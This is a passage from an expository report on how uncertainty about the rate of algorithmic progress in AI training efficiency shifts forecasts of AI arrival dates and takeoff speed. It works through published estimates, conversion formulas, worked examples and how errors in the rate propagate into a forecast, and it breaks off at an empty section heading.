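# How uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress affects forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff

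## What is the rate of algorithmic progress, and why do AI forecasts need it?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods developers use to train AI systems. Its rate is how fast better methods reduce the computation needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance. If developers can match last year's results with half the computation, the rate is a factor of two a year. Forecasters combine this rate with the growth of chip performance and of spending on chips to estimate when AI will reach a given ability and how fast it will improve from there. The rate is hard to measure, and published estimates differ several-fold.

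Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their instructions. They start with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal settings are random, and show it examples. After each example, the training procedure adjusts the settings slightly so that the network does better on similar cases. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes this as trial and error on a huge scale, and notes that it gets more expensive with larger networks and longer tasks. Training is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The total FLOP in a training run is its training computation, usually shortened to "compute".

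A developer can improve an AI system by buying more computation or by making better use of the same amount. Better use comes from new network designs, better methods for adjusting the network's parameters during training, cleaner data, or a better balance between the size of the network and the amount of text used to train it.

Suppose a company trains a language model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model scores 70% on an exam. A year later, another team uses newer methods to reach the same score with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same performance now takes a third of the computation, so algorithmic efficiency has tripled, and the annual multiplier is 3x. If the second team used the full 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its model would be as good as one trained with the old methods on 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

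That last figure is the team's effective compute, or physical training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) explains that one FLOP with 2025 software may do as much as ten with 2020 software. Any year can serve as the base, but it has to stay the same throughout a calculation. Davidson uses 2020, while the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from the research group Epoch AI, uses 2023. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, the two units differ by a factor of 27.

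In Davidson's framework, the effective compute of the largest training run is software quality times FLOP per dollar times dollars spent. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply rough annual growth rates of 1.5x from better hardware, 2.5x from growing investment and 3x from algorithms to get 11.25x, which they round down to 10x. They warn that the uncertainties in these factors compound. If algorithms contributed 2x instead of 3x, the total would be 7.5x a year, and if they contributed 6x, it would be 22.5x.

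### Halving times and annual multipliers

Researchers report the rate in two ways. Some give the annual multiplier and others the halving time, the number of months in which the computation for a fixed performance falls by half. Converting between them takes one step. If efficiency grows by a factor *m* every year, then after *t* years the same performance costs 1/*m*ᵗ of the original computation. This equals one half when *t* = ln 2 / ln *m*, so

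halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *m*

and, in the other direction, *m* = 2^(12 / halving time). Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, work through a halving time of 16 months: 2^(12/16) is about 1.68, or growth in efficiency of 68% a year. That does not mean the computation falls by 68% a year. It falls by about 41%.

| Annual multiplier | Halving time (months) | Computation for the same performance one year later | Efficiency gain after five years |
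|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 32 | 77% | 3.7x |
| 2x | 12 | 50% | 32x |
| 3x | 7.6 | 33% | 243x |
| 6x | 4.6 | 17% | 7,776x |
| 10x | 3.6 | 10% | 100,000x |

The worked examples in later sections use 2x, 3x, 6x and 10x as reference rates.

The last column shows why a small yearly difference matters. If one forecaster assumes 2x a year and another assumes 3x, their estimates of total progress differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year, which is less than the uncertainty in most estimates of a training run's size. The difference grows to a factor of 7.6 after five years and 58 after ten. This is easy to miss in halving times, because fast rates have similar ones. Halving times of 4.6 and 3.6 months correspond to 6x and 10x a year, a difference that grows to a factor of 13 over five years. Forecasters therefore often count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, which can be added from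 year to year instead of multiplied. A rate of 3x a year is about 0.48 OOMs a year, and 10x is 1.

Researchers can use the same additive logic to build up a rate from its parts. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) start from the approximation that training a language model takes 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, where *N* is the number of adjustable settings and *D* is the amount of training text. They then model better algorithms as increasing the effective values of *N* and *D*, each at its own exponential rate. Because *N* and *D* are multiplied, their growth rates add. If effective *N* and effective *D* each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months, so the FLOP needed for a fixed result would halve every 8 months.

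### What a single rate leaves out

The rate of algorithmic progress varies somewhat with the level of performance and the size of the training run, but all this arithmetic treats it as one number.

The measured gain from better algorithms depends on the chosen level of performance, because old methods fail badly at hard tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that early systems can reach an easy target with a modest increase in computation, so the gain from newer algorithms looks small. For a hard target, the old methods might need an almost unlimited amount of computation, so the gain looks enormous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes in its definition algorithmic advances that can make qualitatively new abilities possible, as well as those that make training more efficient. If no amount of computation would have produced an ability with the old methods, the gain has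 no well-defined equivalent in computation.

Some algorithmic improvements help only large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability proportionally only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Beyond that point, capability stops rising. In that model, a rate of progress measured while training runs were growing quickly would not carry over to a period in which they stayed the same size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the possibility that efficiency has tracked the growth of computing budgets more than the passing of time, in which case "3x a year" would partly reflect how fast budgets grew.

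Estimates also differ in what they count. Ho and colleagues count only improvements to pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns from a large amount of text. They leave out later improvements, such as fine-tuning or prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step, which can raise performance substantially on some tasks. Other researchers measure the cost of running a finished model, which is a different quantity, though it is often called algorithmic progress too.

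Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, researchers usually estimate it as the gain in capability that extra training computation does not explain, much as economists infer a country's technological progress from the growth in output that extra labour and capital cannot explain. Any mistake about how much computation contributes therefore makes the estimated rate wrong too.

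### Where the rate enters a forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated ability, and the date depends heavily on which ability is chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, separates the date when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the date when people use it widely and the date when it visibly changes the economy. Forecasts based on training computation are mostly about the first of these dates.

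Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a first important threshold to far beyond human ability. Researchers also define its endpoints differently. Sarma and colleagues measure takeoff speed as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. Davidson measures an earlier period, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Takeoff can therefore be short by one definition and long by the other.

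The rate of algorithmic progress enters these forecasts in three places, and an error in it behaves differently in each.

The simplest forecasts assume a fixed rate of algorithmic progress. The forecaster first estimates a training requirement, the effective compute needed to train AI of a given ability. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report derived this requirement from the size of the human brain and the difficulty of the tasks the AI would have to learn. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead extrapolates existing systems' performance on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to find the effective compute at which AI would take over a company's coding work. The forecaster then uses the fixed rate to project effective compute forward until it passes the requirement.

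Epoch AI's simple model multiplies three projections for each future year: algorithmic efficiency, spending on a training run, and FLOP per dollar. Transformative AI, which Epoch AI defines as AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives in the first year when the product exceeds the compute required to train it. Epoch AI took the rate of algorithmic progress from the historical record in image recognition, scaled it for how much faster or slower progress might be in more general systems, and added a ceiling beyond which efficiency stops improving. Apart from that ceiling, nothing in the simulated future changes the rate. How far an error in the rate moves the arrival date depends on how far the product is from the requirement today and how fast the other two factors grow.

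Other models let the rate change through a feedback loop, with the present rate as the starting value. In Davidson's model, the loop starts from the rate of progress that human researchers had already reached. AI then gradually takes over tasks in the research that improves algorithms and chips. This speeds up research, so effective compute grows faster and the next systems automate more tasks. Davidson also includes factors that slow this loop, such as diminishing returns to research and bottlenecks from tasks that AI cannot yet do.

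Speeding up algorithmic progress widens any disagreement about its original rate. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI help will make algorithmic research go five times as fast, so that five years of progress happen in one. If the original rate was 2x a year, efficiency would now grow by a factor of 32 in a year. If it was 3x, the factor would be 243. Forecasters who disagreed between these two rates would now differ by a factor of 7.6 in their yearly figures, up from 1.5.

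The rate is also evidence of how research effort turns into progress, which bears on whether a feedback loop of this kind speeds up or fades. The case that gets the most attention is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improving AI software accelerates progress while the stock of hardware stays fixed. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains the condition for this using *r*, the returns to software research. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input, meaning all the effort so far, doubles.

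Their illustration uses a simple system that feeds part of its output back in as input. Suppose 200 units of accumulated input yield 20 units of output, and the system reinvests a tenth of that output. Input then grows by 2 units, or 1%. Once input has doubled to 400, output must also have doubled, to 40, to keep input growing at 1%. If output has instead reached 50, the system reinvests 5 units and input grows by 1.25%. Growth therefore accelerates when *r* is above 1, stays steady when *r* is exactly 1, and slows when *r* is below 1.

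Researchers estimate *r* for software by comparing the past rate of algorithmic progress, or how fast efficiency grew, with how fast research effort grew over the same years. If cumulative research input and efficiency both doubled every year, *r* was 1, which is on the boundary. If efficiency actually grew 3x a year, *r* was about 1.6, and if it grew 1.3x, *r* was about 0.4. An error in the rate can therefore change the kind of future a model predicts as well as its date.

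Some forecasts use the same measured rate in more than one of these places, so its errors do not average out. If the rate is too high, then for a given training requirement and record of research effort, the forecast closes the gap too early, starts the feedback loop too fast and estimates a higher *r*.

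## How wide is the plausible range of rates?

Published estimates of the annual multiplier run from about 1.1x to 300x, including their error bars. Anson Ho of Epoch AI found this range when he surveyed the literature for *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). The central estimates are much closer together, at several-fold a year, but they measure different things.

### The first estimates

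In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained image classifiers that other researchers had published between 2012 and 2019. They counted the FLOP each one needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, on the ImageNet test. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which implies a halving time of 16 months, or an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. Cotra drew on this estimate for her biological anchors forecast.

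This method measures the saving directly, but small choices affect the result. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast a network learns, which often raised the newer networks' measured efficiency two- to fourfold. Such choices have less effect on the yearly rate because the gain is spread over seven years. Dividing the total gain by four would lower the rate only from 1.7x to 1.4x.

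The choice of task matters more. Hernandez and Brown found faster progress in translation, where a 2017 system matched a 2014 system's performance using 61 times less computation, an improvement of roughly 4x a year.

For language models, the usual figure of 3x a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. They compared how well each model predicted the next word in two standard collections of text, and estimated how much of the improvement remained after accounting for the size of the model and its training data. In their preferred statistical model, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is equivalent to progress of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rounds the range to 2–6x.

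That interval assumes the statistical model is correct. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions, and when they pooled the ten that predicted best, the central estimate hardly moved (7.8 months) but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. A halving time of 1.5 months would be a 256-fold gain per year. They also noted that their rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, while their data contain no gain as large as 10,000-fold.

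### Selection bias

Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) worked out how estimates of progress change if some developers have better algorithms than others.

In a simplified version of the statistical model, a language model's error falls at a rate β as its developer adds training text, and at a rate β_year as the years pass. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year / β. If the estimate of β is too low, the calculation understates how much extra text helps and attributes too much of the improvement to algorithms.

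Developers choose how much text to train on after seeing how good their algorithms are, which can bias the estimate of β in either direction. If the developers with the best algorithms also train on the most text, gains from the algorithms get attributed to the text, so the estimate of β is too high and algorithmic progress looks slower than it was. If a developer with better algorithms instead stops at a modest amount of text because that is enough to lead the market, the estimate is too low and progress looks faster than it was.

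Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and publication dates from the 2024 study. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year and randomly varied the quality of developers' algorithms. The method's estimate was 16.5% a year when algorithm quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He warned against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed algorithm quality differs between developers.

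Researchers can estimate β without this bias by running experiments that hold the algorithms fixed and vary the text. Such experiments put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 study put it at about 0.04. From a first-pass analysis, Whitfill concluded that the study may overstate progress by a factor of nine. If that held for the whole estimate, the growth rate would be one-ninth as high, so the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years and the annual multiplier would fall from 2.7x to about 1.1x.

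Such a low rate is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better than the company's GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although the two took about the same computation to train. At 1.1x a year, five years of progress would be equivalent to less than a doubling of computation. From this comparison and the scores of other GPT models, Ho's survey derived a rate of 2x to 5x a year. Whitfill listed other possible reasons for the gap in β, and Ho and colleagues had attributed it to the scale of the models in their dataset. The bias gives good reason to distrust the narrow interval of 1.8x to 6.3x but is only weak evidence that the rate is 1.1x.

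### Estimates from current benchmarks

The 2024 study measured next-word prediction on old collections of text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress on the tests that developers now compete on. These tests become too easy within a year or two, so the team combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

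*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training computation, *k* is how much capability rises with computation, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b* / *k*).

To estimate *k*, they needed groups of models that differ in size but share a training recipe. Using such groups also avoids much of the problem Whitfill described. They found three, all from Meta's LLaMA series and each with only four models. The average *k* was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the rate was exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6x a year.

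The rate is very sensitive to *k*. The LLaMA 2 models gave a *k* of 0.20 and a rate of 4x a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models gave a *k* of 0.12 and a rate of 20x a year. The full range across the three groups, including statistical error, was 1x to 50x. The team were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. Without it, the central estimates would be 4x and 5x.

The estimate is higher, about 9x a year with a range of 3x to 40x, when it is based on the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models. The two groups differ because some developers reach the frontier by spending more on computation.

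A still higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least computation that models from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach each level of capability, and finds that it fell 16x to 60x a year. A reader's comment on the post attributed the result mostly to Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient algorithms with a great deal of computation. If the first model to reach a level uses far more computation than necessary, the improvement in later models looks larger than it is.

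Even if the 60x figure is right, it describes how quickly followers can match a leader's existing results with few resources, by copying published methods or training on the leader's outputs. A forecast of when AI first reaches some ability depends on the leaders' own rate of improvement, which is probably slower.

### Why experiments give lower rates

Researchers who retrain models, as Hernandez and Brown did, get lower figures than those who compare models already released. The language-model experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* imply about 2.2x a year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of yearly public recipes and public text datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly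 independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9x a year.

The bias Whitfill describes cannot affect these experiments, because the researchers chose the amount of computation themselves. That could mean the higher estimates are inflated, but the experiments also leave out several sources of progress.

Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a millionth of what a frontier model takes, so they can miss the many improvements that matter only in large runs. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times at 10¹⁷. The 2.2x figure allows for this by extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP. Small runs could also overstate progress, since Patel and Han suspect that better data helps small models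 more than large ones.

Scale-dependent improvements distort a measured rate more when training runs grew more between the methods being compared. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the previous year's methods. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that would have needed 10²⁶ with the old methods, a gain of about 3.3x. If it had used the new methods at the previous year's scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain would have been 2.5x. The difference is modest over one year but much larger in studies that judge a ten-year-old method at today's scale.

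The experiments also used public recipes and left out post-training, when developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an August 2025 analysis which found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had estimated that the transformer was equivalent to about 7x more computation, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. An estimate that leaves out post-training is therefore probably too low for the period since late 2024.

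### Has the rate risen?

Most of these estimates rely on models from 2025 or earlier, and the leading developers rarely publish how much computation they use. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also reported that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds Anthropic's clarification that this figure includes post-training. A commenter replied that the largest models may still have used more.

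If outsiders overestimate the computation behind recent models, they underestimate the rate of algorithmic progress. For example, if their estimates were three times too high for the newest models but correct for models from three years earlier, an estimated rate of 6x a year would really be nearly 9x. Overestimating both by the same factor would not change the estimated rate.

Kaplan's statement that algorithms contributed more than computation is weaker evidence about the rate of algorithmic progress than it looks. If a company's training runs grow 2x a year, the statement would be true at any rate above 2x. It does agree with the benchmark study, in which algorithms supplied about 0.3 of the 0.55 units of capability that the frontier gained each year.

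OpenAI has also published data on how well 13 of its models predicted text after pre-training (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. This measure excludes post-training and combines the effects of larger training runs and better algorithms, so algorithmic progress may not have sped up sevenfold. But the average rate over past years could underestimate the current rate.

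An independent monitoring group came to a similar view of Anthropic, which is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). If its algorithmic progress had sped up by the same factor, a rate of 3x a year would have become 9x.

### Four reference rates

The table gives the main estimates as annual multipliers.

| Source | What it measures | Central estimate | Range |
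|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at the 2012 level, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | 1.6x if AlexNet had stopped early |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, pre-training, 2019–2025 | 1.9x | |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Small experiments extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP | 2.2x | |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Next-word prediction, pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x (95% interval) |
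| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks, most capable models | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks, models with the best algorithms | 9x | 3x–40x |
| Ho's survey for Epoch AI (2026) | Personal judgement, all training | 10x | 2x–50x (80% interval) |
| MIRI (2025) | Followers catching up, 2023–2025 | | 16x–60x |

The slow reference rate, 2x a year, is close to all three experimental results and to the bottom of the 2024 interval. It would be right if selection bias has inflated the other estimates and post-training has added little. The middle rate, 3x, is the 2024 estimate, which many forecasts still use. The fast rate, 6x, is the central benchmark estimate and is near the top of the 2024 interval.

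The last rate, 10x a year, is extreme only as a long-run average. Ho's best guess for current progress is 10x, and Davidson mentions rumours of the same figure inside AI companies. But Ho pointed out that if progress had averaged 10x a year since GPT-2, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later in late 2024, would be about a million times as efficient. He doubted that changes in the algorithms could explain so large a gain, though better data might account for part of it.

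For the leading developers in late 2026, with post-training included, rates of 3x and 6x each seem roughly 30% likely. A rate of 10x or more has perhaps a 25% chance, and 2x or less about 15%. These are rough judgements, whereas Ho puts half of his probability above 10x. For pre-training alone over the past decade, 2x and 3x are by far the most likely rates, and 10x is unlikely.

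## How far does an error in the rate move a forecast arrival date?

In the simplest forecasts, the arrival date comes from a single division. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Cotra's 2020 forecast this way.

Let *G* be the gap, in OOMs, between the effective compute of the largest training run so far and the training requirement. Effective compute grows each year by the sum of two terms, both in OOMs: *c* from physical compute and *a* from algorithms. After *t* years, effective compute has grown by (*c* + *a*) × *t* OOMs. Setting this equal to *G* gives the number of years to arrival:

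*T* = *G* / (*c* + *a*)

Here *a* is the base-10 logarithm of the annual multiplier. The essay uses a gap of about 12 OOMs, starting from GPT-3 in 2020, and Epoch AI's figure of 3.6x a year for growth in physical compute, so *c* is 0.56. The table shows the results for each of the reference rates and for 1.3x, roughly the rate Cotra assumed.

| Annual multiplier | OOMs a year from algorithms | Total OOMs a year | Years to close a 12-OOM gap | Algorithms' share of growth |
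|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 0.11 | 0.67 | 17.9 | 17% |
| 2x | 0.30 | 0.86 | 14.0 | 35% |
| 3x | 0.48 | 1.03 | 11.6 | 46% |
| 6x | 0.78 | 1.33 | 9.0 | 58% |
| 10x | 1.00 | 1.56 | 7.7 | 64% |

An error in the rate moves the arrival date most when the rate is low. Raising the rate from 1.3x to 3x brings arrival forward by 6.3 years, while the larger increase from 3x to 10x brings it forward by only 3.9 years.

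An error in the rate moves the arrival date less when the gap is smaller. With 4 OOMs to go instead of 12, the wait is 4.7 years at 2x and 2.6 years at 10x, so two forecasters who hold these rates would disagree by about two years rather than more than six.

### The elasticity

Economists use the term elasticity for the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. Differentiating the formula with respect to *a* gives −*G* / (*c* + *a*)², which is −*T* / (*c* + *a*). Multiplying by *a* / *T* turns this into an elasticity:

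elasticity of *T* with respect to *a* = −*a* / (*c* + *a*)

The percentage change in the wait equals the percentage change in the algorithmic rate, measured in OOMs a year, times algorithms' share of total growth, with the sign reversed. At 3x a year, algorithms supply 46% of the growth, so a 1% faster rate (about 3.03x) shortens the wait by 0.46%, or about 20 days out of 11.6 years. An error of 0.1 OOMs a year, such as mistaking 3.8x for 3x, moves the date by about a year.

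For large errors, comparing the two waits directly works better. Their ratio is the inverse of the ratio of total growth rates, because the gap cancels out. A forecaster who assumes 3x when the true rate is 6x will predict a wait 29% too long. If the true rate is 2x, the predicted wait will be 17% too short.

Faster growth in physical compute makes all these errors smaller, because algorithms then supply less of the total. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a compute growth rate of 4.5x a year. If algorithms improve 3x a year, that rate lowers the algorithmic share from 46% to 42% and shortens the wait from 11.6 years to 10.6.

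### Errors that cancel and errors that count twice

Some errors in the rate don't change the forecast date, because an opposite error elsewhere in the forecast cancels them. The time-horizon paper shows how this can happen. It starts with the growth of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. It divides that growth by how strongly time horizons respond to compute to get the growth in effective compute. It then subtracts the growth in physical compute to get the algorithmic rate, about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2x to 37x.

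In a calculation like this, overestimating the growth of physical compute lowers the estimated algorithmic rate by the same factor. If physical compute really grew 3.6x a year and algorithms 3x, an analyst who believes compute grew 4.5x will put algorithms at 2.4x. If both of the analyst's figures go into the forecast, total growth is still 10.8x a year and the arrival date is still right. If the analyst combines the 2.4x with a correct compute figure from another source, total growth falls to 8.6x a year and the wait rises from 11.6 years to 12.8. Kaplan has reported that outsiders have typically overestimated the training compute of Anthropic's models. That mistake would distort the algorithmic rate, but it would distort a forecast much less if the same compute data supplied both terms.

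An error in the rate counts twice if a forecaster states the training requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, because the rate then determines both how much progress has already happened and how much is still to come. Physical compute growing at a constant 3.6x a year closes 3.3 OOMs of the 12-OOM gap between 2020 and 2026. If algorithms improve 2x a year, they contribute another 1.8 OOMs by 2026, leaving 6.9 OOMs and a wait of 8 years. At 10x a year they contribute 6 OOMs, leaving 2.7 OOMs and a wait of 1.7 years. The two forecasts are still 6.3 years apart, as they were in 2020.

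If both forecasters instead agreed, from the abilities of current systems, that 5.8 OOMs remained, the wait would be 6.8 years at 2x and 3.7 years at 10x, and their disagreement would shrink to about three years. Keeping an old starting point roughly doubles the effect of an error in the rate.

### Why the late dates spread further than the early ones

The rate is in the denominator, so equal errors in opposite directions do not move the date equally. If the central estimate is 3x, true rates of 6x and 1.5x are errors of the same size in OOMs. At 6x, AI arrives 2.6 years earlier than the central forecast of 11.6 years, and at 1.5x it arrives 4.8 years later.

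The same asymmetry appears with a full probability distribution. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about *a* follows a bell curve centred on 0.48 OOMs a year with a standard deviation of 0.2. This gives a 90% chance that the annual multiplier is between 1.4x and 6.4x. The median wait is still 11.6 years, and the corresponding range is 8.8 to 17.0 years, or from 2.8 years before the median to 5.4 years after it. The average wait is about 12.1 years, later than the median, because the slow cases raise it. Uncertainty about *c* would stretch the late tail further, since it makes very low total growth more likely.

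But the late tail depends on the uncertainty being symmetric in OOMs, and published distributions often lean towards fast rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a log-normal distribution for the growth of efficiency, meaning that the logarithm of the growth rate follows a bell curve. Its median is equivalent to 2.5x a year, with 90% of the probability between about 1.6x and 5.9x. In the 12-OOM example, that distribution gives a median wait of 12.6 years and a range of 9.0 to 15.7. The range is almost even around the median because the long tail of fast rates offsets the effect of dividing by the rate. The interval from the time-horizon paper leans so far towards fast rates that the longer tail is on the early side. Its central estimate gives a wait of 10.9 years, its slow end 14.2 and its fast end 5.6.

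In Epoch AI's 2023 model, the tail of late arrival dates is much longer than division alone would produce. The model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, a median of 2029, and a 90% chance by 2084. Much of that tail comes from limits on growth. The model caps spending on a single training run at a share of world output, with an 80% range of 0.0137% to 1.46%. Once spending reaches the cap, it grows only as fast as the world economy. Algorithmic efficiency also has a ceiling. Epoch AI cautions that extrapolative models like this one can overstate the likelihood of especially long timelines.

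A ceiling on algorithmic efficiency changes how the rate affects the date. If algorithms can contribute at most *L* OOMs, and reach that limit before AI arrives, physical compute has to close the rest of the gap:

*T* = (*G* − *L*) / *c*

If algorithmic progress has a low ceiling, the forecast arrival date depends less on whether the current rate is 3x or 10x a year than on where progress stops. The median ceiling in Epoch AI's specification is about 5 OOMs. With that ceiling, a 12-OOM gap and compute growing 3.6x a year, the wait is 12.6 years for any algorithmic rate above about 2.5x a year, so 3x, 6x and 10x all give the same date. Slower rates still change the date. At 2x, algorithms contribute only 4.2 OOMs by the time AI arrives, so the wait is 14 years, the same as without a ceiling. In Epoch AI's model, efficiency growth slows gradually before it reaches the limit, so the dates do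 not coincide exactly.

### Constant errors and yearly fluctuations

The discussion so far has treated the rate as unknown but constant. The rate could also vary from year to year, as researchers find large improvements in some years and few in others. These two kinds of uncertainty affect a long forecast very differently.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, separated them using historical data on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They treated the logarithm of cost as moving by an average amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster looks τ years ahead, the error is

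error = τ × (true average rate − estimated average rate) + the sum of τ yearly shocks

The first term grows in proportion to time, while the second grows only with the square root of time because good and bad years partly offset each other.

Suppose the rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 OOMs a year. If the rate is constant but not known exactly, the uncertainty after ten years is 10 × 0.2 = 2 OOMs. If the rate instead fluctuates independently each year, the uncertainty is √10 × 0.2, or about 0.6 OOMs. In the 12-OOM example at 3x, the arrival date has a standard deviation of about 2.2 years in the first case and about 0.7 years in the second. A simulation that drew a new rate for every simulated year would therefore make the date look far more certain than one that draws a single rate for each run, as Epoch AI's does.

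A figure of 0.2 is reasonable for both kinds. The log-normal distribution in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has a standard deviation of about 0.18 OOMs a year. There is less evidence for yearly fluctuations, but Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also fluctuated more. Extending their two fitted curves to a technology that improves 3x a year gives fluctuations of 0.24 and 0.37 OOMs. This extrapolation is uncertain, since even the fastest-improving technology in their data, DNA sequencing, improved only about 2.3x a year. Large fluctuations do fit the evidence that algorithmic progress is uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured in logarithms, to two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training text.

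The two kinds of error do not matter equally at every distance. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the average squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/*m*

where *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from having estimated the average rate with limited data. They are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back. Someone who uses five years of data to forecast ten years ahead gets 10 from the shocks and 20 from the estimated rate, so two-thirds of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the average.

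Even this formula is optimistic for algorithmic progress, because it assumes that past costs are known accurately and that more years of data would therefore steadily improve the estimate. Much of the uncertainty comes from measurement errors, such as a mistaken estimate of how much compute contributes, which more years of data don't correct. The disagreement between 3x and 6x is mostly of this kind, so it counts as a constant error.

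Real fluctuations also fall between the two extremes. Farmer and Lafond found good evidence that a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another. If each year's shock carried over at half strength into the next year, and the yearly standard deviation stayed at 0.2 OOMs, the ten-year uncertainty would rise from 0.6 OOMs to about 0.8.

Lasting changes in the rate add far more uncertainty. Suppose the rate undergoes a permanent random shift each year, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 OOMs. The first shift affects all ten years of progress, the second affects nine, and so on. After ten years the uncertainty is again about 2 OOMs, even though the forecaster knew the starting rate exactly.

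There is some evidence of such a shift. In their benchmark study, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capability of frontier models and found a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast. A forecast made in September 2024 from the earlier trend would have slightly underestimated the following year's models, probably because of reasoning models. The break is uncertain, because the same method found one 38% of the time on average in simulated data that contained no acceleration. Still, if total growth in effective compute did double and stayed at the higher rate, the remaining wait would halve, and no average over the years before 2024 would have predicted the change.

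### When the training requirement matters more

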